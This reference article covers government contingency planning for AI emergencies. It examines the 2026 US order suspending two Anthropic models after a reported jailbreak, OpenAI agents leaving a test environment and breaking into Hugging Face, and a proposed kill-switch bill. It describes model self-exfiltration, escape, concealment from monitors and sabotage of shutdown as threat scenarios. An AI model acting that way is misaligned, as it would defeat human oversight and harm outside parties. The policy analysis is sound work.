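# Government Contingency Planning for AI Emergencies

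## What a contingency plan for AI emergencies is and what it is for

A contingency plan is a response prepared in advance for an event that may never happen. It specifies who will act, on what authority and with what measures. Governments keep such plans for epidemics, reactor accidents, bank failures and wars, and researchers and officials now debate what one for artificial intelligence should contain. In September 2024, a group of AI experts that included the computer scientist Andrew Yao called on governments to set up institutions for AI "emergency preparedness", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Two events in the summer of 2026 made such planning a practical concern: a US order that suspended two models made by the company Anthropic, and an intrusion by OpenAI's agents into the software platform Hugging Face.

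"Emergency" has no settled meaning in AI contingency planning. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* uses the word for catastrophic outcomes, such as an AI system escaping its creators and gathering resources for itself. It counts any measure that makes such outcomes less likely as preparedness, which includes a good deal of ordinary prevention. A contingency plan covers only what a government does once something has gone wrong or there are specific signs that it is about to. Most of the plans and proposals concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

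### The parts of a plan

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an unreleased frontier model that copies itself out of its developer's systems and onto rented cloud computers. A plan for this event has to settle who would notice it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency would have to consult, and what law would let it make a cloud company switch the machines off. A government can work through these questions today without any view on how likely the event is.

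The table sets out the seven parts of a plan. The details in the right-hand column are invented.

| Part | What it settles | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | The event that the plan is for | A model copies itself to rented cloud computers |
| Trigger | The agreed condition that starts an action, or a decision on one | The developer or a cloud company reports the copy |
| Decision-maker | Who decides, and who deputises | A named agency head |
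| Legal authority | The law that permits the measure | A power to give orders to cloud companies |
| Prepared measure | What the government will do, drafted as far as possible | An order, ready to sign, to shut down the rented machines |
| End date | When the measure lapses unless someone renews it | Fourteen days after signature |
| Review | When officials revisit the plan | Every year, and after each use |

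The trigger is probably the hardest part of a contingency plan to write. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that the conditions for reporting an AI incident under both the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require harm to have occurred first. Under SB 53, for example, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which are in practice the model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer sees the theft, but the harm happens somewhere else, perhaps months later.

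Gomez and colleagues propose immediate escalation for a short list of events, whether or not anyone has been hurt. The list includes the theft of model weights, help towards chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a developer's loss of control over its own system. They borrow the idea from the World Health Organization, whose rules make a single case of smallpox notifiable. They single out these events because the time to intervene is short, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the damage. The list only triggers reporting, but officials need those reports before they can decide whether to act.

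Other proposed triggers are based on a model's behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* suggests seven indicators, including scheming, manipulation and deception, so that technical staff and executives can agree on a response before a model crosses a critical threshold. AI companies make similar "if-then commitments" to apply a given safeguard if a model shows a given dangerous capability. Mengesha and colleagues point out that people may disagree about where a threshold lies or whether a model has crossed it, and that this disagreement can itself block action. Developers' published thresholds also differ considerably, and outsiders cannot reliably check them. This seems to favour triggers tied to verifiable events, such as a theft, over triggers tied to test scores, although a verifiable event may come later.

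Legal authority takes two forms. A standing authority is an existing power that officials can use without new legislation. Emergency powers become available or expand once someone declares an emergency. The difference can determine whether officials can use a measure at all. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 paper by Egan, Michaels and Withers published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, illustrates this with US law. The president can use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute, to demand information from companies without declaring an emergency. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which governs dealings with foreign parties, requires a declaration, and the emergency must originate wholly or substantially abroad. An emergency caused by a runaway model built in California and running in Texas would fit that condition badly. Authorities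 can also expire. The Defense Production Act's main powers lapsed on 30 September 2025, and Congress had not renewed them a month later.

That lapse came from a sunset clause, which ends a power or measure on a set date unless someone renews it. Sunset clauses are useful in a contingency plan because officials in an emergency act on little evidence, and an end date requires them to review their decisions when they know more.

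Reviewing the plan as a whole keeps it up to date. Egan and colleagues note that the US National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016, went eight years without substantive revision. Old scenarios also skew what a government prepares for. Mengesha and colleagues report that when US officials used 15 planning scenarios to derive a list of national capabilities in the 2000s, 12 of them concerned terrorism. They recommend that governments revisit their scenarios whenever monitored conditions pass thresholds agreed in advance.

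### Policy playbooks and incident response playbooks

People use "playbook" for two kinds of document. A policy playbook sets out the legal powers and policy measures available in a given scenario, who must be told, and who decides. An incident response playbook gives operational instructions for containing and recovering from an incident already under way.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) publishes incident response playbooks for cyberattacks, which take federal agencies step by step through identifying, containing and repairing a breach. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adapts the usual sequence for an AI system that has escaped control, with steps for detection, verification, response and recovery. It splits the response into containment, which stops the incident by cutting off what the system runs on (data centres, networks,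 power), and neutralisation, which removes the threat. A government that lifts containment before neutralisation is complete faces the original threat again, possibly with dormant copies of the system on other machines.

If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model, the response could require two kinds of playbook at once. Security staff would use the incident response playbook to find out which servers to isolate and which logs to keep. A minister would need the policy playbook, which covers whether to restrict similar models at other companies, what statute would allow it, and which allies to call. CNAS wants the US government to write policy playbooks for AI. Officials can try out either kind in a tabletop exercise, where they and others talk through their decisions in an invented crisis.

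### The main scenarios

In a loss of control, human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reserve the term for severe cases, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Some experts find such outcomes implausible, while others take even human extinction seriously. Using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities required. CNAS has since described an OpenAI disclosure of July 2026 as the first publicly known case of models escaping an isolated test environment and hacking a target outside it. That incident fell well short of the severe scenario but involved some of the same abilities. Gruetzemacher argues that response plans only make sense where regaining control is extremely costly but still possible.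 Where it is impossible, all the useful work has to happen beforehand, such as fitting power plants with physical shutdown controls that no software can override.

The scenario with the most evidence is the theft or misuse of a model with strong cyber capabilities. The survey *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) rates the evidence on cyberattacks and fraud as strong, citing many incidents and rapid growth. Bengio and colleagues report that an AI system working on its own in a US government competition found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software. Defenders can use the same skill to find and patch vulnerabilities first, so it is unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more overall. But a thief gets the model without the developer's monitoring, which is why *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*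 (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) urges governments to help protect model weights.

AI could also help someone make a biological weapon. One model outperformed 94 percent of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols, and in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices. However, Bengio and colleagues report that some experts think obtaining equipment and materials, and carrying out difficult procedures by hand, remain serious barriers. This scenario is difficult to plan for because the first unmistakable sign may be people falling ill.

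In the remaining scenario, AI services that hospitals, banks and grid operators depend on fail. This can happen without an attacker or a misbehaving model. Many AI agents built on the same model may fail together, though Bengio and colleagues found little evidence of this so far in deployed systems. A government could also cause this scenario by shutting down a widely used model in response to one of the other three, so a plan for any of those should estimate who depends on the model.

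### Why speed matters

Ordinary US policymaking is slow compared with AI development. Egan and colleagues estimate that a typical federal regulation takes two to three years from proposal to final implementation, including a 60-day public comment period. The CHIPS Act, a law to subsidise semiconductor factories, took over a year to get through Congress. Executive orders are faster, but someone still has to write the policy they commission. President Trump called for an AI action plan in January 2025 and received it 180 days later. In that time, the length of the software tasks that AI models could complete nearly tripled, and the leading score on SimpleBench, a test of basic reasoning, rose from 41.7 to 62.4 percent.

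These figures describe business as usual, and the same CNAS report lists quicker routes. Agencies may skip the comment period for "good cause". CISA can issue emergency directives, and in 2024 it gave federal civilian agencies two days to disconnect a piece of vulnerable network software. Congress negotiated and passed the CARES Act, the pandemic relief law of March 2020, in slightly over a week. The US government can therefore move fast, but these examples have limits. CISA's directives bind federal civilian agencies, not private AI companies, courts and critics watch the good-cause exception for overuse, and the CARES Act passed when hardly anyone doubted that there was an emergency. The delay is likely to be longest when a government needs a new power over private companies and the threat is still in dispute, as in many AI scenarios.

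Some steps also cannot be undone. Once a developer openly releases a model's weights, anyone can download and keep a copy. If the model turns out to be able to automate catastrophic cyberattacks, Egan and colleagues write, withdrawing that capability "would be virtually impossible". A regulation that takes effect two years later can do almost nothing about the copies already downloaded, though it can still govern the next model.

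Mengesha and colleagues examined how much a competent government could improvise in an AI emergency. From a list of 65 government capabilities, they rated 13, such as containing a deployed model or mobilising institutions, against a library of crisis scenarios. They judged that all but one would generally need preparation to be usable in time. Loss of control came out worst, with some scenarios requiring 12 of the 13 capabilities and allowing no substitute for any of them, so a single gap would make the whole response fail. Biological and cyber emergencies could rely on existing institutions. The researchers made the ratings themselves, with at most two raters per capability, and present them as informed guesses.

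### When waiting is the better choice

None of this shows that a government should act early. Policymakers who act too soon may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma". Premature action here means taking a costly measure before the evidence available at the time justifies it. A measure is not premature just because the threat never appears.

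A simple model, created for this reference with made-up numbers, illustrates what a plan changes. Let $L$ be the loss if the threat is real and nobody acts, $p$ the probability that it is real, and $C$ the cost of acting. Acting now averts a share $e$ of the loss. Acting only after confirmation averts a smaller share $d$, but the government pays $C$ only if the threat is real.

The expected cost of acting now is $C + p(1-e)L$. The expected cost of waiting is $p[(1-d)L + C]$. Acting now is therefore better when

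$$p(e-d)L > (1-p)C,$$

which is to say when $p$ is above the threshold

$$p^* = \frac{C}{(e-d)L + C}.$$

Take $L = 100$, $C = 5$ and $e = 0.8$. A government without a plan spends the first weeks after confirmation looking for a legal power and arguing over who is in charge, so say that $d = 0.2$. The threshold is then 5/65, or about 8 percent. With a plan the late response works much better, say $d = 0.6$, and the threshold rises to 5/25, which is 20 percent. The expected costs at three probabilities look like this:

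| Probability that the threat is real | Act now | Wait without a plan | Wait with a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.2 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| 10% | 7 | 8.5 | 4.5 |
| 30% | 11 | 25.5 | 13.5 |

When the probability that a threat is real is 10 percent, a government without a contingency plan should act at once, but one with a plan should wait, because preparation makes waiting less dangerous. A prepared government also avoids acting on many false alarms. An unprepared official who acts right at the 8 percent threshold decides correctly, even though there will be no threat about twelve times in thirteen.

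Nobody can supply a reliable $p$, since experts' AI timelines alone differ by orders of magnitude, as Mengesha and colleagues note. The model is useful for showing whether a plan raises or lowers the threshold for early action, and even that depends on what the plan improves. If drafting the measure in advance also makes it narrower and cheaper, so that $C$ falls from 5 to 2, the threshold with a plan drops back to about 9 percent, which makes early action easier to justify.

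The model's result depends heavily on the assumption that confirmation arrives while there is still something to save. Confirmation may come too late for openly released weights, or for a loss of control from which recovery is impossible. In those cases $d$ is close to zero however good the plan is, the threshold falls to about 6 percent, and preparation gives no reason to wait. Triggers that require confirmed harm have the same effect because they delay confirmation.

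The other assumption is that having the plan does not tempt officials to use it. An order that has already been approved is easier to issue than one that still has to be written, and an agency that has rehearsed a shutdown may be quicker to see a reason for one. For unlikely threats, this could matter more than anything else in the model. At a probability of 1 percent, the plan lowers the expected cost of waiting from 0.85 to 0.45, a gain of 0.4, while acting immediately has an expected cost of 5.2. A one-in-twelve chance that having the plan leads officials to act too soon would be enough to cancel the gain.

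## The June 2026 US order that suspended two Anthropic models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two models released three days earlier. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, and the public one stayed off until 1 July. A Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal described the order as the most significant incursion by US officials into an AI company's operations so far. Officials acted within hours but had no agreed standard for how severe a safeguard failure had to be before the government intervened.

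### From release to shutdown

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic says the model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. The company therefore gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block potentially harmful requests. Another model, Opus 4.8, handles the blocked requests, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

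Anthropic had warned at launch that probably no model could be made immune to jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company therefore blocked a wide range of requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past the classifiers would still be some distance from anything dangerous. A "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, would be much more serious, and Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5.

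Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a narrower method that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone to the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the administration contacted Anthropic on Friday 12 June, according to Fortune (2026).

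According to an Anthropic source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials phoned the company at 1 pm Eastern time that day and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that they did not explain. The models were still running when Commerce's letter arrived, at 5:21 pm according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Users lost access to Fable by about 10 pm.

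According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring the models to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees. This was not an outright ban, and Americans in the United States could lawfully have kept using Fable 5. But the requirement took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Because violations carried criminal penalties, it was safer to cut off all users than to guess which ones were foreign.

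### Where the accounts conflict

The two sides disagree about whether Anthropic could have avoided the order. One official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to get the company to pull Fable. According to an earlier Fortune article (2026), others told Politico that the controls were a last resort and that Bessent had warned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that he was making a bad decision. A senior official also claims, in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, that the company said Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached. People close to Anthropic deny that there was a retreat and say its executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes and never refused to fix anything.

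Most of this comes from unnamed sources with an interest in the outcome. In both versions, officials asked Anthropic to take Fable down, and the company had not done so when the letter came.

The severity of the jailbreak is also disputed. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) contrasts Anthropic's account with that of David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, who said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Fox Business reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to unlock Mythos's full cyber abilities. Anthropic replied that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same exploit demonstration.

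Anthropic is not a neutral judge, and its first account was incomplete. On 12 June it mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities", while its 30 June post also mentioned the exploit code. Its view does have some outside support. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated, according to Spencer Fane's *When the Models Move Faster Than the Rules* (2026). Anthropic also reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested Fable's original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

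In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau that runs export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). The letter gave no details of the concern, so outsiders cannot tell what, if anything, CAISI tested before Commerce sent it.

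### How access returned

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington, and the two sides met daily, at least online. Bessent was one of the main negotiators. On 26 June, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. His letter, quoted in Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026), also exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for that model. Around 100 organisations regained access, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

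In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding. The company promised the government early access to future models and their safeguards, prompt reports of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that he set no criteria for doing so. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

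### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), ten days before the Commerce letter. He had shelved a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, 2026). The draft gave the government up to 90 days with a model before its developer released it to other trusted partners. Some in the industry wanted 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30 (BGR, *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order*, 2026).

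Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified testing process to decide which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then volunteer to give the government access to such a model before release and work with officials to choose trusted partners for early use. The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and CISA, to coordinate finding software vulnerabilities and distributing patches.

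Almost none of this could have helped on 12 June. Agencies had until early July to form the clearinghouse and until 1 August to set up the testing process and the voluntary framework. Spencer Fane reports that the August deadline passed without a publicly confirmed framework. Staffing may be part of the reason, since the administration had cut CISA's workforce by a third, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Even a finished framework would have left a gap, because the order covers models before their release and has no procedure for recalling one already in public use. The clearinghouse handles flaws in ordinary software rather than jailbreaks.

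Critics saw the Commerce letter as a reversal of the order, because Trump had ruled out a mandatory licensing scheme and Commerce then required a licence. The Brennan Center points out that the order gave Commerce only a consultative role in testing. Commerce also acted before the testing process could have started. Officials had reportedly told Anthropic that Fable would be the first test case for the order. Anthropic says it worked with the US government to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch, which is roughly the cooperation the order asks for.

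The legal conflict is weaker than the political one. The order states only that its own section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, and another clause preserves agencies' existing legal powers. Commerce could therefore use its export powers without breaching the order. But the meaning of "voluntary" changed. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the order's route.

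### What the law allowed

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company privately that it now needs an export licence. The letter takes effect at once and needs no public rulemaking. According to Kessler, it also needs no formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes how Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually for specific customers. Commerce probably chose the letter because no other existing power could so plainly stop a private company the same day.

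The order's legal basis was a poor fit. Commerce relied partly on a rule about military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order restricted foreigners from every country. Commerce also cited a statute that permits interim controls on emerging technology. Neither the rule nor the statute settles whether using a model over the internet is an export, a question that the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines.

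The argument depends on the meaning of "release". Releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. But a Fable user sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the model's weights or code. The export-control bureau has treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, and in 2016 it wrote that potential access to technology is not a release.

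The government could reply that access to Fable gives the technology away, because foreign laboratories can train their own models on huge numbers of its answers, a practice called distillation. The Harvard Law Review essay finds this unconvincing because the rules on deemed exports exempt compiled software, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests the government could better argue that an answer that helps someone build a cyberattack tool might itself be controlled technology. That argument would support a ban on certain outputs more easily than a ban on the whole model. In January the House had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted the existing law went that far. The company Legion Legaltech sued over the order on 23 June.

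Even if the courts accepted the theory, the power would cover only foreign persons. Americans lost Fable only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreign users. A company that checked nationality could have kept serving every American user, including any who meant harm. The R Street Institute also objects that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. This shutdown took only hours because a model that runs on its developer's servers has such a chokepoint, but a model with openly released weights does not.

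The alternatives were slower or narrower. The National Emergencies Act lets the president declare an emergency and use powers that other statutes provide, but he must specify which ones. The most relevant of these statutes is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions. The Treasury already uses it to restrict some cloud services to Russia, so it might cover access to a model more naturally than export controls do. However, it exempts "informational materials", which arguably include a model's answers, and the Treasury has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter. An emergency over foreign threats to US information technology was already in force, but it was designed for imports from foreign adversaries.

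The Defense Production Act is better suited to getting information than to stopping a product. President Biden's 2023 order on AI used it to make developers report the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The Act's other main powers let the government make companies fill its orders first and direct scarce materials, which is of little use for withdrawing a model. Anyone relying on the Act in June 2026 also had to establish that Congress had revived the powers that lapsed in September 2025.

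CISA could have issued an emergency directive telling federal civilian agencies to stop using Fable or to patch the software flaws Fable had found. Its directives bind only those agencies. If the worry was that attackers would exploit those particular flaws, patching them would have helped no matter which model the attackers used.

The government could also ask a company to limit a release. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that in late June OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the White House's request. OpenAI objected to the practice becoming a long-term default. A request needs no statute, but it depends on the company agreeing, and the administration argues that Anthropic had not agreed.

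### Justified or blunt?

The case for the order rests on what officials knew on 12 June. The public had access to a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general use without filters, and those filters were the only safeguard. A large investor in Anthropic, with no obvious reason to harm it, had reported that the filters failed to block some of what they should. Nobody could be sure how serious the gaps were or how soon others would find them. Suspending a hosted model is also reversible, but the damage from a successful attack on a hospital or a payment network may not be. The threshold model in the previous section favours early action when acting does little harm and delay is dangerous.

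But officials could have quickly checked the most important fact, which was whether other public models could discover the same vulnerabilities. By the evening of 12 June, Anthropic had already found that they could. A government laboratory with the Amazon report and access to GPT-5.5 could probably have run the same comparison in a day. If the result held, taking Fable offline would have denied attackers very little. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber abilities.

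The inclusion of Mythos 5 is even harder to defend. The reported flaw was in Fable's safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards by design and was available only to trusted organisations. For two weeks or more, the suspension took it away from people who were using it to fix vulnerabilities. The Bloomberg report mentions wider fears in Washington about the theft of model weights and insider threats. Those fears would better explain the restriction on Mythos 5 and on foreign employees, but officials gave the jailbreak as their reason.

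The terms for restoring access also suggest an overreaction. Anthropic blocked only one jailbreak technique and made a set of promises, which would have been weak grounds for putting the model back online if the jailbreak had given the public a cyber weapon. On the public evidence, officials were right to demand an urgent test and a fix, but the blanket suspension was premature. Classified evidence could change that judgement.

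A less charitable explanation is that the order was connected to Anthropic's earlier dispute with the Pentagon. In February the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop contract limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge later found the label unconstitutional. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export controls when they were imposed. The administration's allies deny any connection, and the public record does not prove one. But the government has no good way to refute the suspicion, because it acted by private letter and published no standard.

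Allies had little say in the order, which cut off their access to the models. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the move "baffling", partly because many allied governments already relied on Mythos to find weaknesses in critical systems, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch, but the ban on foreign nationals made no exception for its staff. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister now running for president, wrote that a nation dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Trusted partners in the United States regained access to Mythos 5 first, and on 30 June Anthropic was still negotiating access for international partners.

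### What a plan would have had to specify

In August a group of senators, including Kirsten Gillibrand and Mark Warner, asked the administration which standards, legal powers and agencies governed such restrictions, and how a company could challenge one. A plan written before 9 June would have needed answers to those questions and to several others that the episode exposed:

- How serious a jailbreak has to be. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google are drafting a scale that considers how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others can find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure.
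- Who checks the claim, and by when. CAISI could have a day to try the same task on other public models, with a short pause in access only if the first results look bad.
- Who decides. In June the NSA had the job of designating dangerous models, Commerce signed the letter and the Treasury secretary led much of the negotiation.
- What officials can ask for short of a shutdown, such as a stricter classifier or a temporary block on one type of request, and whether a restricted version like Mythos 5 should stay available when the public one fails.
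- Which law supports each measure, including measures that affect American users, and whether that law is still in force.
- Who keeps access. The developer's foreign engineers may be the people who have to repair the safeguards, and hospitals, utilities and allied governments may be using the model for defence.
- How the company can contest the evidence, what it must do to get the restriction lifted, and the date on which the restriction ends if nobody renews it.

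## US shutdown powers and incident rules after the Hugging Face intrusion

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, a month after the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into the software platform Hugging Face. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. These dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's coverage of it. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21 July and called the incident "unprecedented", according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026).

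The victim therefore raised the alarm, and OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to trace it to its own test. Federal officials could have known about the attack from 16 July and about its source by 21 July at the latest. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill that would make developers report safety incidents to the government, was only a few weeks old, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026).

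Officials could have ordered very little. Lennett reported that the executive order of 2 June had kept federal oversight of frontier models voluntary. An export letter like the one to Anthropic would not have stopped OpenAI from running a test on its own machines with American staff. A broader power might not have helped much, because for nine days nobody in government could have known which company to send an order to. By the time OpenAI knew, it was already containing the agents. A shutdown power matters more when a developer refuses to act, disputes the evidence or cannot stop its own system.

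### What the AI Kill Switch Act would do

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The June order against Anthropic is a more likely origin for the bill than the intrusion, which press coverage presented as the reason for it. The copy on Lieu's website is stamped 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the attack. Lieu's office also complained in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that Commerce had to "awkwardly use an export law" to shut down Anthropic's models.

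The bill applies to companies that operate an AI system and offer it to others, for example as a hosted service. The system must have taken more than $100 million of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices, and the company and its affiliates must together have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. Companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

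The revenue condition may leave a gap. If "such technology" means a particular system rather than a company's whole AI business, the bill would not cover a new model, because it has no revenue from the previous year. Claude Fable 5, for example, was three days old when Commerce acted. A young company with a powerful model and few customers would not be covered on either reading. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) could close these gaps, because it would have to update the definitions by rule within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

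**Preparation.** Within the same 90 days, DHS would have to require each company to be able to stop the model from processing requests, cut off its users, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder options, such as slowing the model, reducing its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving an operation that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version. Officials would have to consider whether any of these steps might disrupt critical infrastructure.

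These options would have been useful in June, when the dispute was over a single jailbreak. Under the bill, companies would carry out the orders, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Officials would not be able to shut systems down directly.

**Triggers.** The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

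- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage;
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

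The bill's examples of loss of control include a system disobeying instructions in critical infrastructure, changing its own safety restrictions or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights.

Only the trigger for deaths and economic damage requires harm, so the bill largely avoids the weakness that Gomez and colleagues found in existing reporting laws. But the loss-of-control trigger has no minimum severity. A coding agent that ignores an instruction and deletes a file could arguably meet it. DHS could then act, though the bill requires any order to be proportionate to the incident.

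The bill allows an emergency order only after an incident has occurred, but some supporters describe a wider power. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said the bill would let the government act when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The text mentions credible risk only in the part on what companies must be able to do.

The Secretary would act through the director of CISA and would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the director of national intelligence, but would not need their consent. This would settle who decides, which was unclear in June. It would also assign the work to CISA, despite the agency's staff cuts.

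A company that receives an order must carry it out as soon as practicable, preserve the model's weights and operating records, and tell affected users if possible. DHS would then check compliance, through an on-site inspection if necessary, and report to Congress.

The bill would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident after becoming aware of it. If the 15 days had started when OpenAI identified its agents on 20 July, the report would have been due on 4 August, more than three weeks after the attack. A report at that point could still help people learn from the incident, but it would come much too late for deciding on a shutdown. The bill sets no shorter deadline for incidents that are still under way.

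DHS could fine a company up to $2 million a day for breaking the rules and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, after notice and a hearing. For a company at the revenue threshold, $20 million is nearly fifteen times its average daily revenue from the technology. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, it is about a third of a day's revenue, so the company could afford to disobey for some time. The government could also go to court.

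The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The order stays in force meanwhile, and the request fails if the Secretary does not answer within five days. The company can also petition a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

**Duration.** An order has no end date. The bill does not require anyone to renew it, and it sets no conditions for lifting it.

### Would the bill have covered the two incidents of 2026?

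The text of Lieu's bill is a poor fit for both the Hugging Face intrusion and the dispute over Anthropic's models, though his office presents the bill as a response to both.

A covered incident has to happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside an internal OpenAI evaluation, with an unreleased model. OpenAI could argue that the exclusion applies. DHS could reply that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, and that the agents left the test when they attacked another company. DHS's reading seems more sensible, but the bill does not define "other structured testing", so the two sides could end up disputing the term during an emergency.

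The exclusion has a reasonable purpose. Developers deliberately provoke dangerous behaviour in tests, and if every time they succeeded counted as an incident, they would have a reason to test less. A narrower exclusion could cover only behaviour that stays inside the test environment, so that any effect on an outside party would count as an incident.

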